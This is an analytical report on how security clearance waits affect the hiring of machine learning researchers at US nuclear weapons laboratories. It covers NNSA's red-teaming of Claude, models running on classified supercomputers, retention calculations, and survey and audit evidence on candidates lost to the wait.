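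An AI modelling postdoc at Sandia might both run red-team evaluations, which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and package models for classified systems. Sandia allows hybrid work, so presumably some useful work can be done before a Q clearance arrives. A new hire could spend the wait red-teaming an open model.

### Testing commercial models for nuclear weapons knowledge

In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model to find out whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable then available, in a top secret environment. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to last until February 2025.

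The testers needed clearances mostly because of the work itself rather than where they did it. A tester must know how real weapons work to tell a dangerous answer from one that is plausible but wrong. A list of the correct answers would also be a guide to weapon design, even if every answer came from a model trained on public text. An AI company therefore can't do this part of the testing alone, however good its researchers are.

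According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year and then gave the company a list of risk indicators. These help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy and medicine. The list became the basis for a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds.

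FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the classifier was tested on more than 300 invented prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson said that this protected customers' privacy. NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly, though the classifier can still flag innocent conversations. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic announced that the classifier was already running on Claude traffic and that the company would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

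The indicators are presumably unclassified, since the classifier runs on ordinary customer traffic and Anthropic plans to share the approach. If so, an engineer at Anthropic could build nuclear safeguards without a clearance, though the official who checked her results would need a Q clearance. A machine learning researcher who cares about this risk could therefore work on it outside a weapons laboratory, but would have to join one, or NNSA, to find out whether a model's answers about weapons are right.

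The number of Anthropic employees who had clearances for the project is not public. Anthropic describes the red-teamers as NNSA staff. Someone with a clearance must have installed and maintained the model in the top secret environment, but that person could have worked for the government, Amazon or Anthropic.

The partnership's future became doubtful in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it. The Department of Energy then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's products, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. At the time, Claude was available across Livermore, Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

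The review's effect on the nuclear testing is unclear. Sandia's March 2026 advertisement still listed experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as desirable. In April, Livermore still named Anthropic's models among those its business systems engineer might use. Neither is strong evidence that the partnership survived, because hiring managers often reuse old text. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would lose the agency's help in checking new models. Candidates who want this work may want to ask whether it still exists.

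### Biological and chemical risks

Classified information about biological threats is not Restricted Data, so in principle an L clearance is enough for access up to the Secret level. A researcher who tests whether a model can explain published laboratory methods may need no clearance. Livermore's uncleared AI safety postdoc includes work on models for "bio assurance".

The posts at Los Alamos have stricter clearance requirements. The project leader there must be able to obtain both a Q clearance and SCI access. The role would support A-9, a team that uses and evaluates AI to prepare for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, and whose customers include intelligence agencies. A manager who handles all these projects needs the clearance for the most sensitive one, even if she works mostly on biology. A specialist on a single open project might not need it, but she would have to check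 with the team.

A role can also require clearance because of the computer it uses. ExecutiveGov listed guardrails against biological threats among the uses of Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network. A biologist who works on those guardrails needs clearance to use the machine, even if all her data come from journals.

### Models in weapons simulations

Ruth's job falls into this category. It involves classified data, a classified machine and probably a desk in a restricted area. Weapons physicists run simulations that can take a long time even on a supercomputer. A neural network trained to imitate such a simulation can give an approximate answer much faster. Assurance means finding out how far to trust that answer, especially for conditions that the training runs didn't cover.

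The Los Alamos trustworthiness scientist would do this for turbulence, shock waves, the strength of materials and the detonation of high explosives. Each subject has an open literature, and Los Alamos offers the chance to publish in journals. The job probably requires a Q clearance because of the weapons codes and the designs that physicists run through them. A new hire can therefore start on published problems, but she has to wait for her clearance before she can show that her methods work for the weapon itself, which is the result her employer needs most.

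Los Alamos let applicants to its nuclear deterrence AI group choose between Los Alamos and Ann Arbor, Michigan. The Michigan option may appeal to people who don't want to live somewhere remote, but it does not avoid clearance delays, because both locations required the same clearance.

### Supporting models on classified computers

Los Alamos inaugurated its Venado computer in April 2024 and used it for a year of general science before moving it to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025). The laboratory had planned the move from the start. A researcher without a clearance who used Venado in its first year would have had to stop when it moved, even if her project hadn't changed.

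In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, with help from Microsoft, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories (OpenAI, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). By August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on the classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and it is unclear which model Venado runs now.

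Los Alamos National Laboratory described earlier projects with OpenAI that improved AI safety and assessed the reasoning of o1, an older model. Those projects took place before Venado moved to its classified network, so they did not depend on that network. People without clearances may therefore have taken part, though some of the work could have been classified for other reasons.

Once a model is on a classified network, the company's engineers can't fix it over the internet. Cleared staff from the laboratory or the company have to install updates, investigate faults and check that the model still behaves properly after each change. The number of employees who hold clearances for this work is not public for either OpenAI or Anthropic. An outside safety researcher who wants to examine how o3 behaves on weapons problems also can't see the logs without a clearance, even if she helped to train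 the model.

More of this work is probably coming. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. The system should make it easier for weapons researchers to use AI on their real data, and each project that moves there will need cleared engineers. Some unclassified posts might disappear as projects move, but laboratories may also need more people to develop and test models on unclassified systems first.

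Much of the technical work is the same across clearance levels. Livermore's business systems engineer and the research engineer at Los Alamos would both build retrieval systems, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The Livermore engineer would need an L clearance to work with purchasing and personnel records, while the Los Alamos engineer would need a Q clearance and SCI access to serve customers that include the intelligence agencies. An engineer with those skills could shorten the wait for clearance by weeks by choosing a job that involves less sensitive documents, or avoid it by taking an uncleared post.

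### What citizenship means for the candidate pool

Only US citizens can hold a Q or L clearance, so non-citizens could respond to at most six of the 22 advertisements: the five that require no clearance and the mixed one at Los Alamos. Livermore states that two of its postdoctoral posts without a clearance requirement are also open to applicants without US citizenship.

Section 3112 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, the annual defence policy law, generally bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from certain non-public areas of the laboratories. Livermore applies the restriction to its AI safety postdoc but exempts people who are also US citizens or permanent residents (green card holders). Los Alamos describes the same exemption for green card holders and specifies that the ban covers citizens from Hong Kong and Macau.

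Sandia's advertisement for an uncleared AI security postdoc is stricter, excluding citizens of the four countries unless they are also US citizens, with no exception for green card holders. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence could therefore apply to Livermore but not for this Sandia post. It is unclear whether Sandia reads the law differently or has a stricter policy of its own.

Other foreign researchers can apply for posts that don't require a clearance, subject to the Department of Energy's checks. At Livermore, anyone who stays longer than 179 days in a calendar year must fill in a background form and pass an identity check. Los Alamos puts foreign nationals through a separate review under a departmental order on foreign access. The US Air Force also screens Sandia's employees in New Mexico, because the lab's main site is on an air base. These checks may also delay a start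 date, but the clearance statistics do not cover them.

The effect on recruitment is hard to measure because the number of machine learning researchers in the United States who are not citizens is uncertain. Data on where researchers took their first degree are a poor substitute, because some graduates of foreign universities have since become citizens. The share of foreign students on doctoral programmes is also misleading for senior posts, since it leaves out people who graduated years ago.

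The citizenship requirement could greatly reduce the pool of eligible researchers under any plausible figure for the share who are not citizens. If 40 percent of qualified researchers were not citizens, a laboratory would have to reach about 167 qualified people to find 100 who could hold a Q clearance. If the share were 60 percent, it would have to reach 250. Both percentages are invented, but faster clearance processing would not reduce the number of people needed in either case.

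Some foreign researchers can eventually become eligible for a Q clearance by naturalising. A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, or after three if married to a citizen. Livermore limits its AI safety postdoc to three years, so a researcher who received a green card shortly before starting would probably have to leave or find another uncleared post before she could apply for a Q clearance. Sandia can extend a postdoctoral appointment to a total of six years, which might be long enough. But staff jobs that don't require a clearance seem to be rare, so a laboratory may have no permanent job to offer a foreign postdoc after training her for three years.

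## How a months-long wait should affect a candidate's choice: a calculation

Suppose Ruth receives two offers in the same week, one from Livermore that depends on a Q clearance and one from an AI company that wants her to start next month. If she chooses Livermore, she could spend about five months without the work she took the job to do, and possibly without pay. Other employers can approach her throughout, and the Department of Energy might deny her the clearance at the end. It seems obvious that this would push people towards industry, but how much depends mostly on what Ruth does during those five months, which the official processing time doesn't measure.

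### How quickly AI companies hire

AI companies sometimes take months to make an offer. According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, applicants usually hear back about a week after they apply and within a week of each later stage, including the final interviews. Glassdoor's *OpenAI Engineer Interview Questions* gives an average of 32 days for the whole process, based on user reports. For Anthropic, the interview-preparation site Interview Query gives three to five weeks for AI engineers, while Exponent, a coaching site, gives one to four months from application to offer. Huyen, in *Timeline*, from an older guide to machine learning interviews, put Google and DeepMind at six weeks to three months and said that start-ups could finish in days.

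A weapons laboratory could match many of these times up to the offer, but it falls behind afterwards because the candidate's clearance case is only beginning when a company's new hire may be about to start work. Well-known researchers can move even faster. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described how Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, announced that she was leaving and within days was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

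The shortest known deadlines went to people far more sought after than Ruth. OpenAI's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, complained that Meta was making OpenAI employees offers that expired within hours (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI made the same complaint in a blog post, quoted in The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, but about offers to "a handful" of researchers. OpenAI was also losing staff to Meta, so it was not a neutral source. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, instead tells candidates to take their time and finish any other interviews first.

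AI companies don't seem to publish how long new graduates usually have to answer an offer, but postdoctoral hiring in physics gives a rough comparison. Croon, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *The Postdoc Accord in Theoretical High Energy Physics*, analysed offers that applicants had posted on a public "rumour mill" between 2018 and 2023. Most institutions in the field had agreed not to demand an answer before 7 January. Applicants took an average of 12 days to decline the December offers they turned down. The sample of 326 offers is incomplete, because not everyone posts, but these applicants are closer to Ruth in age and training than the subjects of most hiring research are. If an AI company gave her three times as long, 36 days, she would still have to answer 15 weeks before an average Q decision, so choosing the laboratory would mean turning down a firm offer for a conditional one.

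Livermore can gain something by giving Ruth more time to answer. Darden School of Business' *The Mathematics Behind Exploding Offers* describes a model by Zorc and Tsetlin in which a job seeker with a long time to answer becomes choosier about other offers, because she has one to fall back on. In a related model, Li and Zhao (2024), in *Acceptance Deadlines and Job Offer Design*, found that a longer deadline helps an employer hire people with promising alternatives but makes it lose some of those with weaker ones. But a clearance wait extends the fallback past the day Ruth accepts, because she can keep looking for another five months and leave the laboratory only if something better turns up.

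### What research on delay has found

The best-known evidence concerns delay before an offer. *The effect of job offer timing on offer acceptance, performance, and turnover* (Becker, Connolly and Slaughter, 2010) used the records of 3,012 candidates at one large company, 906 of them students. Both students and experienced workers were more likely to accept offers that came sooner after the interview, and those who joined after quick offers performed no worse and were no more likely to quit. Managers may have made faster offers to candidates who were already keen, which would exaggerate the effect. A laboratory controls how soon it makes an offer, so it can act on this finding regardless of clearance delays.

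For *The Importance of Recruitment in Job Choice*, Rynes, Bretz and Gerhart (1990) interviewed 41 students at a US university twice during their job search. Twenty said delays had definitely affected their willingness to take a job, or named employers that had replied too late to matter. Nine had lost interest in an early favourite because of delay, and those nine had more job offers than the rest. But graduate students and people with work experience were less likely to turn down a site visit because the invitation came late.

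These results are mixed for Ruth, a graduate student with several offers. The delays in the study were also mostly unexplained silences, which strong candidates tended to take as a sign of a disorganised employer. A few students were more forgiving, some because the employer had warned them, which Livermore can do on the first day. Two studies from the 1980s had found no harm from delay, but Rynes and colleagues pointed out that one relied on recruiters' impressions and the other lost many of its participants.

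The gap between accepting a job and starting it is a closer match in timing, though not in the people involved. Speer, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See Them, Now You Don't*, examined 157,154 accepted offers for entry-level jobs at a North American telecommunications company. In 4.1 percent of cases, the new hire failed to appear on the first day and gave no notice. Each extra week between acceptance and start date raised the odds of this by about 22 percent. The average gap was only 25 days, and the pattern should not be extended to 20 weeks, because it would then imply, implausibly, that more than half of new hires fail to appear without notice. Call-centre recruits also have less at stake professionally than a researcher whose future colleagues all know one another.

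The same team surveyed 205 people who had recently failed to turn up for a new job and 229 employed people who never had. Those who failed to turn up reported weaker communication from the employer before the start date and were more likely to have had other offers. Ryan, Ali and colleagues also found that timely communication strongly affects what applicants think of an employer. Ruth's future manager could call her every month at almost no cost to Livermore.

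### A model of candidates who leave

Suppose a waiting candidate has the same probability p of leaving each month. The share of candidates remaining after m months is then:

Share remaining = (1 − p)^m

| Monthly probability of leaving (p) | After 1 month | After 5 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 2 percent | 98% | 90% | 85% |
| 5 percent | 95% | 77% | 66% |
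| 10 percent | 90% | 59% | 43% |

A Q clearance takes about five months on average, and a Top Secret clearance at a defence contractor takes about eight. If 5 percent of those waiting dropped out each month, Livermore would need about 13 acceptances to have 10 people left after five months.

The values of p are assumptions. Two benchmarks help to narrow them, though neither comes from people waiting for a clearance. The venture capital firm SignalFire tracked staff whom AI companies hired between 2021 and early 2023. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic still had 80 percent of its hires two years later, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. That means between 0.9 and 1.8 percent left each month. People who have started a job would give up colleagues, a salary and often shares by leaving, so a candidate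 who is still waiting is probably easier to poach. The telecommunications study suggests a higher rate for people who haven't started. Losing 4.1 percent over an average of 25 days is equivalent to about 5 percent a month, not counting anyone who told the employer they were withdrawing.

Many employers might approach Ruth. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from the data company Zeki on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Many of those recruits were presumably more experienced than Ruth, so the figures are better evidence of a high p for a senior specialist than for a new graduate.

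Using a single p for everyone also ignores differences in who leaves. If half the candidates are in heavy demand and leave at 9 percent a month, while the other half leave at 1 percent, the average in the first month is still 5 percent. After five months 79 percent remain, slightly more than the simple model predicts, but the half in heavy demand now makes up only 40 percent of them. A laboratory that counted only how many candidates remained would think it had done a little better than expected, even though it had lost a disproportionate number of those other employers most wanted.

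### Three ways to spend the same five months

In each row of the next table, the Department of Energy takes five months to decide. The calculation assumes that Ruth's chance of leaving each month is 5 percent before she starts, 2 percent while she does unclassified work, and 1 percent once she begins the intended work. It also assumes that unclassified work is worth half as much to her research as the intended work. Her salary is again an invented $150,000, near the bottom of the $146,340 to $222,564 range that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertised for a machine learning developer.

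| What Ruth does | Chance she is still there after five months | Pay lost | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot start until cleared | 77% | $62,500 | 5 months |
| Starts at once on unclassified work, at full pay | 90% | None | 2.5 months |
| Starts after six weeks, with interim access | 89% | $18,750 | 1.5 months |

Letting people start early on unclassified work keeps about as many of them as giving them interim access after six weeks, and it is far easier for a laboratory to arrange.

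Faster processing mainly helps candidates who cannot start work until they are cleared. If Ruth were one of them, cutting the department's decision time from five months to three would raise the chance that she would still be there after five months from 77 to 84 percent. If she were already doing unclassified work, the chance would rise only from 90 to 92 percent. Even if clearance took eight months, a laboratory that gave her unclassified work throughout would have an 85 percent chance of keeping her for that period, compared with 82 percent if she waited three months to start and then did her intended job for five.

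These results depend heavily on the assumption that people leave less often once they have useful work to do. The two benchmarks support it, but they come from very different workers. If Livermore filled Ruth's five months with training courses and she found them as frustrating as sitting at home, p might stay at 5 percent. Her chance of staying would again be 77 percent, although she would have been paid. The laboratory would have spent $62,500 on her salary without making her more likely to stay.

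The lost research time matters more in a short appointment. Five months is 14 percent of a three-year postdoc but 7 percent of a six-year term, the longest that Livermore offered its machine learning developer. The timing also matters, because a new graduate may need a publication soon after her doctorate to stay competitive, while an established researcher can more easily rely on earlier work.

The risk of refusal changes the averages very little. The Department of Energy doesn't appear to publish a refusal rate for Q applicants, but the Pentagon official's estimate that 98 percent of cases end favourably implies a risk of about 2 percent. Applying it to the table lowers Ruth's chance of reaching her intended job to 76 percent if she waits to start, 89 percent with unclassified work and 88 percent with interim access. If she waits at home and is then refused, she loses much more than the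 average suggests, because she has given up $62,500 and a firm offer that has long since expired. The 2 percent figure is also probably too low for a candidate who knows that she used cannabis last year or has large unpaid debts.

### How the wait compares with the pay gap

For many candidates, the difference in salary will matter more than the wait. Interview Query puts average base pay at $363,000 for AI engineers at Anthropic and $200,000 for software engineers at OpenAI, with total compensation above $700,000 at both companies. The site relies on candidates' reports, and a new graduate might get much less. Suppose that an AI company would pay Ruth $250,000 a year in cash and that she plans to stay three years wherever she goes. She would earn $750,000 at the AI company. At Livermore, on $150,000 a year with five months unpaid, she would earn $387,500. Only $62,500 of the $362,500 difference,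 about a sixth, comes from the wait, and the fraction would be smaller if the AI company also gave her shares.

If the rival employer paid the same $150,000, the wait would account for the whole difference in earnings. Clearance delays should therefore matter most when a laboratory competes with universities, non-profit institutes and other employers that pay similar salaries. A candidate who is considering Livermore over a company that pays several times as much already values something else more than money, and losing another $62,500 may not change her mind. It might if she has student loans and no savings, because she would need the money during the five-month wait rather than spread over three years.

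### Reasons the wait may matter less

The calculation so far assumes that Ruth can start on the day she accepts, but often she won't be able to. If she accepts in January and defends her thesis in June, most or all of an average Q case can run while she finishes her doctorate, without her losing income or research time. Someone with a job can do the same by staying in it, though her employer then has five months to offer her a raise. For both, the relevant wait runs from the day they could have started to the day they begin useful work, and it may be zero. They could still be refused clearance, and they may have to turn down other offers before they know the outcome.

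People who want to work on national security may also be more patient than the model assumes. Some evidence suggests that AI researchers don't choose employers on pay alone, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a long wait, because the employers they were choosing between could all hire them quickly. Fortune (2025) reported an investor's claim that several researchers had turned down very large offers from Meta and joined OpenAI or Anthropic instead, and Anthropic had the best retention in SignalFire's data without matching Meta's pay.

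Freedom to publish could also help the laboratories in their open research. DeepMind tightened its publication rules and introduced a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's researchers told Nolan that this may have made it less appealing to research-minded staff. But Ruth's best results at Livermore might be classified and never appear in a journal.

Finally, a clearance has some market value. In *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), a survey by the job board ClearanceJobs, holders of a Q or L clearance reported average total pay of $127,155 in 2025. Respondents who were employed but no longer in cleared jobs averaged $98,054. The two groups may differ in age, occupation and location, so the difference of about $29,000 does not measure the value of a clearance. Among respondents whose pay rose, only 3 percent gave a higher clearance as the main reason. *What a Security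 Clearance Is Actually Worth* (2026), an article on another job board, notes that federal wage data do not isolate a clearance premium.

For a machine learning researcher, the benefit is probably smaller than the survey suggests. The average Q or L holder earns less than the lowest salary Livermore advertised for its machine learning developer, and a company that builds consumer AI products has little reason to pay extra for a clearance. A Q would help Ruth more if she later joined a defence contractor, an intelligence agency or another weapons laboratory, because she could usually start classified work there much sooner. She would lose most of that advantage if she spent more than two years in uncleared work.

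## What surveys, hiring records and testimony show about lost candidates

The monthly leaving rates in the retention calculation were assumptions, because nobody has published a count of machine learning researchers who turned down or left a weapons laboratory over a slow clearance. The available evidence covers other groups, namely the laboratories' computing staff, their workforce as a whole, engineers at defence contractors, and AI researchers who have given their views on government work. Several witnesses with direct knowledge believe that delay loses candidates, but none gives a number. The hiring records suggest that the laboratories fill most of their posts despite the delays.

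### Computing staff at the weapons laboratories

*Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a National Academies study of NNSA's computing needs, has a chapter on the staff who build the agency's large simulations. The study says new staff need a long time to get up to speed, partly because of the clearance process and partly because the work crosses several disciplines. That delay concerns people who have already joined a laboratory, and the study gives no figure for those who stayed away.

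The committee blamed the laboratories' recruiting problems on competition from industry, a shrinking supply of science and engineering graduates, and difficulty in hiring diverse and international talent. But the share of new US computer science doctorates in AI-related fields rose from 14.2 percent in 2010 to 23 percent in 2019, while the shares in scientific computing and several other specialties fell. A laboratory hiring machine learning researchers therefore has more graduates to approach than it used to, though more of them are foreign and more employers want them.

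According to a 2020 Department of Energy report quoted by the committee, a strong new computer science graduate could regularly get more than $300,000 a year in salary, bonus and shares from a large internet company, and a senior researcher could get seven figures. The report came from the department's scientific computing programme, which mostly funds open research. If open research groups have the same trouble hiring computer scientists, clearances are probably not the main cause.

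### Offers declined across the weapons complex

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) has the best hiring records. The auditors collected data from six contractors at seven NNSA sites, which employed about 55,000 people in fiscal 2022. The sites include factories and a test site as well as the three weapons laboratories. From fiscal 2018 to 2022, outside candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of the contractors' job offers. NNSA officials generally consider a rate near 80 percent good.

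At most 20 in 100 offers failed for any reason. Representatives of each site gave several reasons for refusals, including pay and benefits, location, and a hiring process that took too long. GAO didn't report how many refusals each reason accounted for. The complaint about slow hiring may have little to do with clearances. A laboratory requests a clearance only after it has made an offer, so candidates who say the process took too long may mean the weeks before the offer or the months they expected to wait for a clearance.

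A larger problem with the acceptance rate is that it misses candidates who withdraw after accepting an offer, as well as those who hear about the wait and never apply. For example, a candidate who accepts Livermore's offer in January and gives up in April still counts as an acceptance.

An average across so many kinds of job could also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose machine learning researchers received one in 100 offers and accepted 40 percent of them, while everyone else accepted 85 percent. The overall acceptance rate would be about 84.5 percent, and NNSA would see nothing wrong. The contractors did tell GAO that they had trouble meeting hiring goals for some scientists and engineers.

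Staffing levels are consistent with the acceptance rates. Six of the seven sites had at least 93 percent of their planned staff in every year GAO reviewed, and most were near 100 percent in most years. The seventh tracked hiring instead, and in fiscal 2022 it made 115 percent of its planned hires. Contractors write these plans themselves and may revise them during the year, so a laboratory that expected to find few AI specialists could plan for few and meet its target. Three sites also said filling their posts had taken considerable effort.

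Departures are harder to interpret. Between 5.3 percent and just over 12 percent of staff left each year, with a peak in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs. Retirements made up between a quarter and more than half of departures. The total includes people who quit while doing unclassified work and waiting for a Q clearance, but it doesn't count them separately, and it leaves out people who accepted a job but never started.

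NNSA did not collect exit surveys from the contractors or data on how long the contractors took to fill particular posts, which could have filled some of these gaps. NNSA officials told GAO that they had heard anecdotally about slow hiring and would like the data, and the agency agreed to review what information it needs. In a companion audit of NNSA's own federal workforce of about 1,800, GAO found that the agency did not regularly check whether its recruitment efforts worked or which recruiting events produced the most candidates.

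### What the laboratory directors said

*Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024) covers what the three laboratory directors said about recruitment at a conference in early 2024, and it does not mention clearances. Los Alamos, led by Thom Mason, had hired 2,500 people in 2023, about three times what he expected in a normal year. Livermore had grown by more than 3,000 people in five years, and its director, Kim Budil, said it was in a good position on recruitment and retention. All three laboratories had reduced departures.

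The directors worried most about housing. Mason said there were too few homes around Los Alamos, and James Peery of Sandia described very high rents in Livermore. In Albuquerque, Peery said, the lab was losing people because of schools, crime and health care. He also said that staff were leaving disproportionately between their third and seventh years. Nearly all of them would have long held clearances by then, so a faster clearance process would not have kept them.

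Budil also mentioned an obstacle that comes from classified work itself rather than the wait for clearance. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), Livermore was still struggling to offer staff in classified programmes the hybrid schedules that many people entering the job market had come to expect. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Security Administration Faces Personnel Shortage* (2012) describes an earlier GAO study, which found that NNSA was at a disadvantage with younger candidates because its staff worked in secure areas where they could not use personal phones, email or social media. GAO's suggestions included faster clearances, but these would not have removed the restrictions.

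These statements are reasonable evidence that the wait did not stop the laboratories from hiring large numbers of people when a Q clearance took about five months on average. They are weaker evidence about hiring AI staff in 2026, because Budil credited part of Livermore's success to a technology industry downturn that had reduced competition for skilled workers in the Bay Area, and AI companies have since recruited aggressively.

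### Two audits from the years of the Energy backlog

GAO directly examined the effects of slow Department of Energy clearances twice, and its conclusions seem to conflict. In December 1987, while the backlog of overdue reinvestigations was growing, GAO found that the lengthy clearance process lowered productivity, raised costs and created security concerns. In 1993, after the backlog had almost gone, GAO interviewed 20 contractor representatives about the delays of the late 1980s. They could not recall or document any significant problems, and described most of the delays as inconveniences they had "worked around".

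Both can be true, because a contractor that gives an uncleared engineer other tasks for a year loses some of her output but can still meet its deadlines. The interviews also took place several years after the worst delays and relied on memory. A contractor that had kept no record of candidates who gave up would have had little evidence of losing them, and GAO did not interview the candidates.

Virtually all the representatives said they were happy with clearance times in 1993, when a Q clearance took about as long as Ruth's would. But they had just come through much longer delays, which would make that wait look good. No technology company was then offering their physicists several times their salary. The Cold War had also ended, and GAO expected changes in the weapons complex to reduce the number of clearances needed.

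In its 1993 audit, GAO recommended closer control of contractors' checks on applicants. The department responded with a lasting rule change that required contractors to establish a person's suitability before requesting a clearance.

### What AI researchers think of government jobs

For their survey in *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) wrote to 2,325 people who had completed AI doctorates at leading US universities between 2014 and 2018. Between November 2019 and January 2020, 254 people replied, including 146 US citizens. Of the respondents, 31 percent were likely to consider a government job, compared with 75 percent for a university and 68 percent for a large company. Citizens were more open to government jobs than noncitizens.

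Respondents rated a typical government job lowest of all the sectors for growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, and freedom to pursue their own research interests. Around two-thirds considered each of these extremely important. Government did better on social impact. Among the citizens, 42 percent named social impact as a main reason for choosing a job after the doctorate, and 41 percent named salary.

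The survey had no question about clearance delays, so it can't show that delays are unimportant. Respondents who disliked the idea of a long wait could express that only indirectly, perhaps by giving government a low score for its culture. The answers may also apply poorly to the weapons laboratories, because someone who was picturing a job at a federal agency might think differently about a contractor-run laboratory with some of the world's largest supercomputers.

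One result suggests that laboratories lose some candidates long before clearance delays can matter, by never contacting them. Fewer than one in five respondents had ever heard from a recruiter about a government or non-profit job, whereas most had heard from a company or a university.

Some researchers object to military work itself, and faster clearances would not change their minds. For its report *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects. The title combines one respondent's reason for taking such work with another's reason for refusing it. Nearly 40 percent were neutral and 38 percent positive, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), which leaves fewer than a quarter opposed.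 The survey asked only about the Pentagon, and nuclear weapons might well put off more people.

### Engineers waiting at Raytheon and CISA

The most detailed testimony about delay comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2018), held when about 700,000 cases were pending across the government. Jane Chappell, a vice president at the defence contractor Raytheon, told senators that nearly 4,300 of the company's 64,000 employees were waiting for clearances, including almost 300 software and systems engineers in the business she ran. Another part of the company had 400 to 500 new hires who could not start their jobs. Chappell said that delays sent top talent to other industries, but did not say how many people had left.

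Chappell described a graduate who moved across the country to Tucson for a Raytheon job and worked at a petrol station until his clearance came through. A Raytheon executive met him there while he was still waiting. Chappell said that candidates for manufacturing jobs, many of whom could not afford months without pay, often took other work before they received even an interim Secret clearance. To avoid losing people this way, Raytheon often started them on unclassified tasks and eventually passed the cost on to its customers.

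Raytheon was asking Congress to speed up clearances, so it had an interest in stressing the harm. Its employees also waited far longer than Ruth would, because a first Top Secret clearance took them an average of 500 days in 2017, more than three times the recent average for a Q. If 5 percent of waiting candidates left each month, 77 in 100 would remain after five months and 43 after 500 days. Even if Chappell was entirely right about Raytheon in 2018, the same may not be true of Livermore today.

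She also described people leaving after they received their clearances. A commercial competitor hired away an entry-level software engineer once he had a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material. It offered him 15 percent more base pay, a $20,000 signing bonus, $20,000 in shares, an annual performance bonus of 20 percent and $25,000 a year for keeping the clearance. Slow processing contributes to such losses only indirectly, by making cleared workers scarce. A weapons laboratory would be most likely to lose staff this way to companies that need cleared engineers for classified computing.

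In September 2026, Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that about 250 people whom the agency had screened and hired were waiting for clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). CISA, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks, had lost about a third of its staff during the first year of the Trump administration and was trying to rebuild. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported the same number.

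A queue of 250 could form whether or not the agency is losing recruits. Suppose clearances take five months. If 50 people join the queue each month and all of them stay, 250 will be waiting at any time. If 55 join and 5 percent of those waiting leave each month, the queue will still hold about 250, but the agency will be losing 12 or 13 people a month. Andersen would have to publish the number who withdrew for anyone to tell these cases apart.

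### Applicants across the government

At the 2018 hearing, Senator Mark Warner said he had heard from many people who took other jobs because they could not afford to wait for a clearance. The Performance Accountability Council wrote in its progress report for April to June 2026 that many otherwise qualified candidates had given up on government work rather than go through vetting, but it gave no figures. The council leads the reform, so it has reason to portray the old system harshly, although officials are usually reluctant to admit that the government drives people away.

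The council complains of onerous paperwork, personal questions, duplicate forms and repeated fingerprinting, as well as waits of several months. Candidates who gave up for any of these reasons would fit its description, but a shorter investigation would have kept only those who gave up because of the wait.

The government plans to start collecting data from an applicant survey in December 2027. Until then, as ClearanceJobs noted in May 2026, information about applicants' experience consists largely of anecdotes. DCSA intends to run the survey as part of the background investigation, which could leave out lost candidates. People who read about the process and never apply will not receive the survey, and those who withdraw partway through may not either, unless DCSA specifically asks them.

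### Pay, location, drug rules and privacy

Pay is the best-documented obstacle to hiring. All six contractors in GAO's 2024 audit said they had difficulty competing on salaries and benefits. One said it could match rivals' base pay but not their bonuses and stock options, which matter a great deal at AI companies. The government adds to the problem by delaying changes to contractors' pay and benefits, many of which NNSA must approve. One contractor told GAO that a decision could take three to six months. NNSA aims to decide within 60 days of the official request but did not track how long decisions took.

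NNSA let the contractors raise pay in mid-2022, and annual departures then fell from more than 10 percent to about 8 percent in fiscal 2023. NNSA officials credited the raises, but departures also fell across industry and the rest of government that year, so the laboratories might have kept more of their staff even without the raises.

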